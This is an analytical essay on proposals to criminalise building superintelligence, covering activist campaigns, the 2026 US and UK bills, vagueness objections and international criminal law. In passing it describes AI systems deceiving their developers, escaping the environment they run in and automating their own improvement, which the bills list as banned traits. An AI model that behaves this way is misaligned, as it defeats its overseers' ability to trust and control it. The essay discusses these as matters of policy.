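# Should building superintelligence be a crime under national or international law?

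## Who wants superintelligence outlawed, and what making it a crime would add

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that surpasses human abilities across most or all domains. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the nearer milestone of AI that roughly matches human abilities across most tasks. Several of the largest AI companies have named superintelligence as a goal. Some campaigners want governments to outlaw it because they think nobody could control it and that it might kill everyone. Some of them want AGI outlawed too. In September 2026, lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom put forward bills to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Both bills include prison terms.

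Campaigners define AGI and superintelligence differently. *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026) uses the common definitions, in which AGI matches human intelligence across many tasks and superintelligence surpasses it in virtually all cognitive areas. Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, sets AGI higher, as an AI more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human across all domains. Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI sets superintelligence higher still. Interviewed for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, he described autonomous systems that can outcompete humans, and groups of humans, at all tasks. A machine that beat every individual scientist but lost to a large laboratory would be superintelligence by Khan's definition, AGI by Stop AI's, and not yet superintelligence by Leahy's.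 If building superintelligence were a crime, the choice of definition could decide whether the machine's developers were guilty.

### How the demand reached two legislatures

The best-known version of the argument behind the campaign is in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals at odds with human survival, and that people might get no second chance to correct it. He wanted researchers to work out how to control such a machine before anyone built one, but he did not propose criminal penalties for building it.

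OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought the worry to a mass audience. In March 2023, as Morgan (2026) recounts, more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed a letter asking companies to pause further AI development. Weeks later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not ask for a ban, but campaigners have relied on it ever since. A prosecutor might also use it to argue recklessness, which in criminal law means going ahead despite a serious risk that a reasonable person would not have taken, because these executives had acknowledged the risk in writing.

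Organised protest began at about the same time. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Fortune (2026). PauseAI requires its members to obey the law, but two activists who met through it, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, wanted civil disobedience and helped to start Stop AI. In September 2025 Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, while Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, where Trazzi stopped on medical advice after fainting (The San Francisco Standard, 2025). In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) found 22-year-old Elliot Callender on the tenth day of a new hunger strike outside Anthropic on 2 December 2026.

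The demand became more respectable in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, brought together scientists and celebrities to support a call to prohibit superintelligence. Meanwhile, ControlAI argued for prohibition to lawmakers in person. Leahy, who has testified to Congress, says most of the people he has talked to there had not heard of the issue.

### Four things people call a ban

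In October 2026, protesters across the United States called on Congress to freeze AI development, an event KQED covered in *Freeze AI Now*. Political demands like this one have no legal force, so no company was required to do anything in response.

A prohibition is a legal rule against doing something, whatever the sanction for breaking it, and can come from a statute, a treaty or a judge. Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, describes a November 2026 lawsuit in which four nonprofits asked a court to freeze development at five leading AI companies. If the nonprofits win, the companies must stop development, but no one will have been convicted of a crime.

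Some prohibitions carry a regulatory penalty. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The organisation pays the fine, and none of its staff gets a criminal record.

If an act is a criminal offence, the state can prosecute and punish those who commit it, and for individuals the punishment is often prison. Prosecutors must normally prove both the forbidden conduct and a mental element, meaning what the accused intended, knew or disregarded. Leahy wants governments to "criminalize the creation of superintelligence", which he compares to building a nuclear bomb. The comparison holds in that building the bomb is itself a crime. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, a person who knowingly takes part in making an atomic weapon without authority faces at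 least 25 years in prison, and prosecutors need not show that anyone planned to use it. The comparison is less exact on definitions, because people agree on what an atomic weapon is but not on what superintelligence is.

### What punishing individuals is meant to add

The case for prison is that a company expecting superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars can treat a fine as a project cost borne by its shareholders, while executives and engineers would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. Deterring engineers may matter more, because training a frontier model requires a team of scarce specialists, who could refuse an unlawful instruction and easily find other work. How much the threat of prison would deter either group is uncertain. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does, so a criminal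 ban might deter very little if nobody inspected data centres.

The second reason is that criminal law can apply before anyone is harmed. Civil liability compensates people after an injury, and if the campaigners are right about extinction, there will be no claimants or courts left. Drunk driving is already a crime even if the driver gets home safely, and conspiracy is a crime even if the plan is never carried out. An offence of building superintelligence would also have to apply before any harm, and probably before the machine is running, because a prosecution after that point may come too late. Drafters are therefore drawn to punishing precursors, which are the capabilities, resources or research aims they regard as steps towards superintelligence. But the earlier the law applies, the more ordinary research it is likely to cover.

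A criminal conviction, unlike an administrative fine, also expresses condemnation on behalf of the public. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher who went to jail over a protest at OpenAI, has called it "unconscionable and reprehensible" that AI executives know the dangers and carry on. A conviction would express that sort of judgement, but it would carry weight only if the public agreed. Many people in AI laboratories believe they are making the technology safer by building it themselves, so a court that jailed them would be condemning people who, as they see it, were trying to avert the disaster that the law is meant to prevent.

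### How far each demand goes

Stop AI's written proposal is the broadest. The group wants governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI, destroy the existing models and ban new ones permanently. It defines general-purpose AI as any model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The leading chatbots of 2026 are all well past that level, so the proposal would mainly withdraw products already in daily use and only incidentally address superintelligence. Governments would also disband the companies devoted to such models, track computer hardware as they track nuclear supplies, and ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A new US agency would oversee all this, staffed only by people who believe that controlling AGI is impossible.

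The proposal includes a compute threshold, a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. Stop AI would first set it at 10^25 operations, roughly what it thinks GPT-4 needed. Because better algorithms achieve more with each calculation, it would then lower the cap ten-trillion-fold, to 10^12, with a phase-out to avoid the collapse of infrastructure. An ordinary laptop performs 10^12 operations in about a second, enough to train a toy network that reads handwritten digits and not much more, so a criminal statute with this cap would make many students offenders. Stop AI seems to have confused computing speed with total computation. It justifies the lower cap by comparison with IBM's Watson computer, but the figure it gives for Watson is in operations per second, while a training cap limits the total number of operations.

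The proposal is broad, but it does not define an offence, specify a mental element or set a sentence. It mentions criminal records only once, in reference to those of the protesters. The group also makes a shorter public demand, which its interim leader described to Levy in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* as a "permanent global ban". That demand does not specify a punishment either.

PauseAI wants an international treaty to halt the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. An international agency would approve training runs. Such a treaty would place duties on states, and each state would decide whether to enforce those duties at home with licences, fines or prison.

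Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has gone further on enforcement. Writing in *Time* in 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His ultimate sanction is therefore force between countries, which is more severe than a prison sentence. MIRI has since drafted a treaty for an enforced international ban.

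In October 2024 ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence from being built for 20 years. Under the plan, governments would prohibit superintelligence and some precursors, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems or that can break out of the environment their developers run them in. Developers of powerful systems not covered by the ban would need a licence. By 2026 ControlAI's American director was explicitly asking for criminalisation.

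The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Headlines called this a ban, but Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who supports the statement, said it was not one "in the usual sense". The Decoder quotes him describing it as a "proposal to require adequate safety measures". That description fits the requirement for scientific consensus but poorly fits the requirement for public buy-in, since the public might not want superintelligence even if it were safe. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. A petition can leave that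 open, but a criminal court would need an answer before it could decide whether the prohibition was still in force.

The breadth of a ban and the severity of its penalties are separate choices. Stop AI would outlaw most of the current industry but names no punishment, while Leahy would outlaw a much smaller class of systems and wants building them to be a crime.

### The blockade of OpenAI and the necessity defence

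Prosecutors have so far used the criminal law against protesters. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of them. KQED reported that the offices were closed that day, a Saturday. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told the group they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

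The defendants planned to plead necessity, which excuses a person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. In California, defendants must show that they acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one they were trying to avert, and reasonably believed the act was necessary. Protesters can seldom show all this, because a judge can point to lobbying, lawsuits and lawful demonstrations as alternatives. It was also hard to argue that chaining the door of an empty office would prevent any harm. To support the defence, an investigator served a subpoena on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on stage at a public event in November 2025. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that the court quashed it the following month.

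Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. In June 2026 a jury convicted her on four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news article, reported that jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. According to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026), she received 14 days in jail, of which Khan expected her to serve seven, and began the term on 14 August. Several news outlets believe that she is the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

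The verdict shows that OpenAI's work is currently lawful, but it doesn't settle whether superintelligence is dangerous. California's two business offences protect only a *lawful* business, and before he locked the chain Reichstadter had told onlookers that OpenAI's was "not a legitimate business". Under current law he was wrong. A statute that made building superintelligence a crime would make him right about that part of the company's work. It would also weaken any necessity defence, because protesters could call the police instead.

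Her case also gives a small reason to doubt that criminal penalties would deter AI developers. Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail, told Gazetteer SF that she was willing to accept the consequences, and said after her sentencing that she would continue to organize. Prison is unlikely to frighten people who believe that the future of humanity is at stake, as some of the people building these systems do.

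### What the polls asked

Stop AI's evidence of public support comes from the AI Policy Institute, an American organisation that commissions polls on AI. In a poll dated 2 September 2023, 63% of Americans chose the answer "Yes, regulators should aim to actively prevent AI superintelligence," and 67% favoured restricting how powerful models can become, even at the risk of American companies falling behind China. Stop AI prints these answers without the full questions or the number of people asked, and respondents tend to agree when offered a ready-made "yes".

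In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, 60% supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban, which is roughly Stop AI's position, with people who would accept the technology if it were proven safe, which is roughly Stuart Russell's.

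The three polls got similar results across two countries and two years, which is some reason to take them seriously even though groups that want tighter rules on AI paid for all of them. They measured support for prohibition, but none of the questions mentioned prison, and all three polls came before the bills of September 2026, so respondents had no proposed prison sentence to approve or reject. Someone who wants regulators to prevent superintelligence may well object to jailing a software engineer for working on it.

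## What the American and British bills would punish, and whether the offence can be defined

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in Congress as S. 5493 on 23 September. The definition of superintelligence changed between the two dates. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which would have outlawed AGI. The introduced bill covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also ban any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its performance at other tasks, and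 the introduced bill adds any system capable of destroying humanity.

### The American bill

The performance test does not specify which humans the machine must outperform. The leading models of 2026 may already outperform an average adult on work done at a keyboard, but probably not the best specialist in every field. A jury would also have to decide what counts as a domain and whether the machine outperformed humans in most of them.

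Prosecutors could usually avoid these questions, because the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. The list includes the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three others: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any one of the six, and running it only inside the company counts as deployment.

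Because the ban covers possession and funding, it reaches well beyond AI laboratories. Read literally, it covers a university that downloads a model able to deceive people, and perhaps an investor who buys new shares in the developer. Possessing things like explosives is already a crime, but people with explosives can usually tell what they have. The owner of a model may learn of a dangerous capability only when somebody finds a way to bring it out.

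Recklessness would be enough for a conviction, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to build a banned system. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The sponsors' summary compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, although the Atomic Energy Act's minimum of 25 years is harsher. For companies, the summary proposes a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, because dissolving a company does not delete its models.

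The bill would separately pause all work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, whatever those systems can do. The pause would begin at once and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Developers would then need a federal charter. Congress could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely by withholding the department's budget.

The bill is very unlikely to pass soon. Republicans control Congress, President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, and the bill will lapse with the current Congress if it isn't enacted by early January 2027. Some people who share the sponsors' worries think it goes too far. Marcus (2026), responding to the 3 September announcement in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was open to a temporary pause lasting years and wanted a federal AI agency, but opposed a permanent, unilateral ban. Several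 employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the introduced bill even though it could put their colleagues in prison.

### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to Parliament on 8 September 2026. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI drafted it with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, as a first step towards an international agreement. ControlAI's May 2026 draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 clauses, but the version Sobel presented may differ.

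Clause 3 of the draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to neutralise, displace, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition does not compare machines with people. A specialised hacking system that could disable the country's defences might therefore qualify even if it could do nothing else, while a model that outclassed every human scientist would not qualify unless it could also threaten national security in this way. Under the American bill's performance test, the scientific model would probably qualify and the hacking system probably would not, though the hacking system would still have a precursor trait.

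Under clause 7, a person commits the main offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop such a system or facilitate its development, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. Facilitating includes work designed to materially improve a "precursor skill". The draft lists four such skills, which a system must be able to carry out without meaningful human direction: conducting cyberattacks, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code is a defence to the intentional offence.

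The draft defines recklessness more broadly than English law usually does. Since a House of Lords ruling on criminal damage in 2003, English courts have generally required proof that the accused was aware of the risk. Under clause 8, failing to give the risk "due consideration" is enough if a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have gone ahead. The clause also presumes a substantial risk wherever the work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. A developer who honestly failed to think about superintelligence could therefore be guilty if a reasonable expert would have thought about it and stopped.

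Clause 14 makes it an offence to intentionally pursue a "precursor accelerant", a research aim that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The Home Secretary must make regulations specifying the automation of AI research as one such aim.

Under clause 17, individuals could be imprisoned for life. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if the offence continues. The court would also have to confiscate the relevant models, data and hardware, and normally order their destruction. Automating AI research would carry the same penalties as building superintelligence, which is severe given that the research may never lead to superintelligence. Judges would have to consider an offender's seniority and efforts to reduce the risk, so a junior programmer should get much less than the maximum.

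That programmer would have more trouble avoiding conviction. Under clause 22, anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to a company's offence is treated as having committed it too. Individuals have a defence if they can show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who recognised the danger and argued against the project, but kept working on it, could not use this defence, because they knew what they were contributing to. The draft does promise protection for whistleblowers and a scheme for people who report their own accidental breaches, which would give that engineer a reason to go to the authorities.

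Some of the drafting needs correcting. For example, the penalty for ignoring the prescribed precautions refers to a subsection about reviewing a government assessment instead of the one that creates the offence. A parliamentary committee could easily fix that, but the bill may never reach one. It is a private member's bill that the government has refused to back, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

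### The vagueness objection

American courts can strike down a federal criminal statute as too vague under the due process clause of the Fifth Amendment. The statute must give people fair notice of what it forbids and must not leave police, prosecutors and juries free to decide for themselves whom to punish. If every leading laboratory arguably possesses a banned system, the Justice Department can choose which to charge, and an administration might choose the company whose chief executive had criticised it.

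The most relevant precedent is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk or decide how much was too much. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence has a similar problem, because it doesn't specify how likely that outcome must be, how soon it must come, or how much further work may come first. Supporters of the bill can fairly reply that the clause in *Johnson* made judges imagine a typical case of each crime, whereas a training run is real conduct, and the Court said it did not doubt the validity of laws under which juries assess the risk of what a defendant really did. A court might also treat the six listed traits as the whole definition, which would make "could lead to" much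 less important.

In Britain the objection would rest on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires that people be able to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what conduct is criminal. The European Court of Human Rights does not apply this requirement very strictly. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996) it upheld a supermarket manager's conviction for unlawfully selling medicines, even though French courts had disagreed about which products were medicines, partly because it expected people in business to take special care over legal risks. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to AI companies, which have far better lawyers. British judges also cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can interpret it narrowly or declare it incompatible with the Convention, but an Act declared incompatible stays in force until Parliament changes it.

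A more practical objection is that both bills define what they forbid by what the finished machine could do. A laboratory needs to know when to stop training. If that depends on whether the finished model could defeat the British army, neither the laboratory nor an inspector can know it in advance. After training, the prosecution would need experts to testify about a catastrophe that has not happened, and the defence could easily find experts who disagreed. Road traffic law avoids much of this difficulty by setting speed limits as well as punishing dangerous driving, and the precursor offences are meant to work like speed limits.

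Schlangen objects in Reason that the bill's limit is below what AI systems can already do. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits, so by the sponsors' account it would outlaw the systems that leading laboratories are developing now. The argument is strong on hacking but weaker on research, because "automate" could mean automating the whole process, which is more than current models do, and a court would give the statute's words more weight than a press release. But a system needs only one of the traits to be banned, and the ability to deceive humans would probably cover most chatbots.

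### Whether intent, regulations and testing can fix the definition

One reply is that the mental element protects people who break the law by accident. The US Supreme Court has accepted that requiring intent or knowledge can make an imprecise law fairer. English law also tolerates some imprecision. Juries in manslaughter cases decide whether a doctor's negligence was "gross", and in 2004 the Court of Appeal held that this was certain enough for Article 7. But intent or knowledge must relate to some fact, and if nobody can say which systems are banned, it is hard to say what the accused should have known. A recklessness test also gives laboratories a reason to avoid testing their models for dangerous abilities and publishing the results, since doing so gives prosecutors evidence that they knew the risk. A careless rival leaves less evidence. The British draft partly addresses this by counting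 a failure to consider the risk as recklessness, but that makes the offence broader.

Regulators could instead fill in the details, as governments do when they add a new drug to the list of controlled substances. The British draft relies heavily on this approach. The Home Secretary would specify precursors, prescribe the precautions that developers must take, and review the reasoning behind those precautions at least every six months. Regulations could also set thresholds for a material improvement in a precursor skill, but these would count as evidence and "not conclusive evidence", so a laboratory that stayed below every threshold could still be guilty. The underlying test is whether an expert would see a "meaningful increase" in the skill, and experts may well disagree.

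The best reply is that precursors, unlike superintelligence, can be measured today. An inspector can count the operations in a training run or test whether a model can break into a computer without help. But dangerous skills overlap with useful ones. A model that gets better at finding and fixing security flaws will usually get better at exploiting them. Under the British draft, ordinary progress in programming could therefore trigger the presumption of a substantial risk.

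Compute thresholds are the clearest of these proxies and also the quickest to go out of date. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so the American pause would stop work on successors to most of the leading chatbots. But if better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations in 2026 would need fewer than 10^25 by 2030, and a developer could build its equivalent without reaching the limit. Congress could lower the threshold over time, as Stop AI proposes, but that would bring ever smaller developers under the law.

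Britain faced this choice with drugs. Its laws originally named particular substances and chemical families, and chemists kept altering molecules to get round them. In 2016 Parliament banned psychoactive substances by their effect instead, and lawyers were soon arguing over whether laughing gas and poppers counted. A ban on superintelligence would probably need both a general definition to catch evasion and specific limits so that honest developers know what is allowed. Prison would then be easier to justify for breaking the specific limits than for misjudging the general definition.

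### One laboratory under both bills

A laboratory could train a model with 10^26 operations and then use it to do much of its AI research. This hypothetical is close to real. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used internal company data for its November 2026 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

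Under the American bill, the laboratory would break the law by training the model during the pause, because the run is ten times the threshold. After the pause it would need a charter and would still have to comply with the ban on precursors. That ban covers the *capacity* to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, so the laboratory could not avoid it by promising to use the model only for medicine. If its figures resembled Anthropic's, lawyers would argue over whether a doubling in the rate of improvement, only part of it due to AI, meant that the model had "greatly" accelerated research. Schlangen accepts that this is debatable. Executives who had read an assessment like METR's would find it hard to claim they were unaware of the risk.

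The British draft would not make a large training run an offence in itself. The government would monitor large suppliers of computing power, and suppliers would have to report any crime they suspected. Guilt under clause 14 would depend on how the laboratory organised its research, because clause 6 bans pursuing automated AI research only where the AI acts with "material autonomy". This means that the AI determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, without a person having specified or approved them before each material stage.

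Suppose the model proposes a hundred experiments every evening, and a researcher reads and approves the list before any of them run. The AI has influenced the research, but there is no offence under clause 14 because a person approved the experiments in advance. If the laboratory instead lets the same model choose each new experiment from the results of the last, and the researcher reviews the work on Friday, the laboratory is pursuing automated AI research. Its managers could then face life imprisonment, even if the model makes the same discoveries.

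This distinction makes some sense, because campaigners fear AI that improves itself faster than anyone can follow, and compulsory approval would slow the process and give someone a chance to stop it. But the draft does not explain what makes a stage "material", or how closely the researcher has to read the list. Under clause 5, on precursor skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count. Clause 6 has no such wording, so a laboratory could argue that a researcher who repeatedly clicks "approve" with little or no scrutiny has satisfied it. A judge might reject that argument, but laboratories could not be sure until a case had gone to trial.

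Approval would not protect the laboratory from the main offence either. If the research made the model materially better at cyberattacks, the court would presume a substantial risk under clause 8 and ask whether a reasonable laboratory would have continued. METR's estimate would not settle the matter under either clause, because it measures how fast models improved and not who approved each stage of the work. A prosecutor would need the laboratory's internal records. The published assessment omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The British draft would let inspectors demand such records, but only activities carried out in the United Kingdom can be an offence, so it would apply to research that Google DeepMind does in London but not to research that Anthropic does wholly in San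 Francisco.

Casar has since proposed a narrower ban. The day after METR published its assessment, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. Such a bill could leave out deception and the other traits that ordinary chatbots share, and it would not require a jury to compare a machine with humanity. It would still have to define recursive self-improvement. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to his September bill, which according to Reason uses the term once and never defines it. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would criminalise programmers who use a coding assistant, but a laboratory could get around a ban on fully automated research by keeping one person involved.

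## Whether international law could make it a crime

A national ban has limited reach. The British draft would not cover research done in San Francisco, and a laboratory whose staff faced prison in one country could move to another. International law could address this in two ways. An international court could try developers for an international crime, or states could agree a treaty against superintelligence and each punish breaches in its own courts.

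### Who calls it a crime against humanity

Few people have argued in print that building superintelligence is a crime against humanity. The closest thing to a legal version of the claim is a footnote in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest that governments explore "expanding the concept of crimes against humanity" to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". Existing law presumably does not cover this case, since the concept would need expanding.

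Other critics make a moral accusation. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the leading companies' course "morally impermissible". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he calls for binding international agreements to stop them, but he does not call their work a crime. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* condemns the companies for acting without the public's consent. The online essay *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* goes further, calling for those people to be "ostracized, and punished", but through social disapproval. Stop AI makes broad demands, but its written proposal does not use the phrase "crime against humanity".

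### The Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, defines a crime against humanity much more narrowly than ordinary speech, in which the phrase can mean any appalling act that threatens many people. Suppose the executives of an AI lab train a system they believe has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and so far nothing has gone wrong.

Under Article 7, prosecutors would have to prove at least one act from a list that includes murder, extermination, enslavement and torture. Training a model is not on the list, and murder and extermination require deaths. The list ends with "other inhumane acts", but those must cause great suffering or serious injury, so merely creating a risk of injury would not qualify.

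The act must also be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and the accused must know about the attack. The attack need not be military, but it must involve repeated acts from the list and follow from a state's or an organisation's policy of attacking civilians. A company might count as an organisation, but one that hopes to sell its system to the public does not have a policy of attacking civilians.

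The mental element is just as hard to prove. Article 30 normally requires that the accused meant to cause the harm or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Executives who put the risk at 10% think the harm probably won't happen. The court's judges decided in the 2009 case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, that Article 30 does not cover recklessness. A charge of attempt would fail for the same reason, because the executives hope to avoid killing anyone.

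Judges could not fill these gaps themselves, because Article 22 forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. It also allows a conviction only for conduct that was a crime within the court's jurisdiction when it took place, and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. Even if the system later killed thousands of people, prosecutors could prove the deaths but still not an attack or intent.

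The court's limited jurisdiction is a separate problem. Under Article 25 it tries only individuals, so it could try a company's executives but not the company itself. The United States and China, where most of the leading laboratories are, have not joined. The court can normally act only if the accused is a citizen of a member state or the crime took place on a member's territory. Britain is a member, so the court has jurisdiction over Google DeepMind's staff in London. It might also have jurisdiction over an American developer if people died in a member state, because in 2019 its judges accepted jurisdiction over deportations from Myanmar, a non-member, to Bangladesh, a member. The UN Security Council can also refer cases from non-members, but the United States and China could each veto a referral.

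### Postericide

An international offence that covered the laboratory would therefore have to punish recklessness and apply before anyone had died. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes such an offence, which she calls postericide, in *Endangering Humanity* (2017). She defines it as intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Her two worked examples concern climate change, but she includes AI among the dangers she has in mind.

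She begins by noting that nobody can calculate how much a given activity raises the chance of extinction. Following the philosopher Henry Shue, she thinks the exact figure does not matter if three conditions hold. The possible loss must be massive. It must be likely enough, meaning that people understand how it would happen and can see the conditions for it building up. The cost of preventing it must not be excessive.

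Next she defines near extinction by whether an "extinction mechanism" is operating, meaning a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued. Counting people is not enough, because a small population might be safe and a large one might have a day left. A person commits the forbidden act by doing the kind of thing that creates such a mechanism or makes an existing one worse.

McKinnon bases the crime on human security, which is people's protection from dangers such as violence, hunger and disease, together with a reliable prospect that the protection will last. An extinction mechanism would destroy that security for everyone alive and for those born later. She does not base the crime on the badness of extinction itself, because philosophers disagree about why it would be bad if there were no future people, and she doubts that international criminal law exists to protect, for example,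 the progress of human knowledge.

McKinnon would punish people for creating a danger, as the law does with drunk driving, where prosecutors need only show that the driver was over the limit. She accepts that international criminal law currently has no crime of endangerment, although many national systems do.

McKinnon finally argues that the new crime belongs in international law. On one theory, international law protects basic rights against widespread or systematic violation, and an extinction mechanism threatens everyone's rights. On another, people tried for international crimes answer to all of humanity, which has an interest in not dying out. The philosopher Larry May's theory is less helpful to her, because he thinks an international crime must target people as members of a smaller group, such as an ethnic minority. McKinnon rejects that requirement, and she seems right to, because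 endangering everyone should concern the world at least as much as endangering a minority.

The argument works better for climate change than for AI. Shue's second condition is that people understand how the loss would happen, and McKinnon herself puts AI among the technological dangers for which there is much less evidence or reliable theory. Campaigners would answer that researchers have since caught AI systems deceiving their developers, but that falls far short of a well-understood mechanism of extinction. The comparison with drunk driving has the same weakness, because legislators can use crash records to set an alcohol limit but have no such records for superintelligence.

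McKinnon also sets aside the downsides of prevention, even though Shue's third condition depends on them. This leaves out a familiar climate debate about the price of clean energy and, for superintelligence, most of what opponents of a ban care about, such as the medical discoveries that a ban might delay. She does acknowledge that the new crime could backfire by weakening an already fragile court or by encouraging rich and powerful people to hide their activities.

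### Omnicide, ecocide and the hopeful developer

Omnicide is the intentional destruction of humanity. Those who want to outlaw it propose a separate convention, because the law against genocide protects only national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, and crimes against humanity require an attack on civilians. A law against omnicide would cover a doomsday cult that built a machine to kill everyone. It should be easy to agree on, since hardly anybody defends the conduct, but it would not cover a company that built superintelligence without intending to destroy humanity.

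The effort to criminalise ecocide is further advanced. In 2021 a panel of lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation defined ecocide as unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge of a substantial likelihood of severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding it to the Rome Statute in September 2024, but the statute does not yet include it. Belgium has made ecocide an offence under its national law.

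The panel's definition shows that international lawyers can draft a crime around risk, but it would suit AI badly. It covers damage to the environment, and a superintelligence that killed people with an engineered virus might leave forests and oceans healthier. The panel also defined "wanton" as reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. A developer who sincerely expected to cure most diseases could claim large benefits to weigh against the damage.

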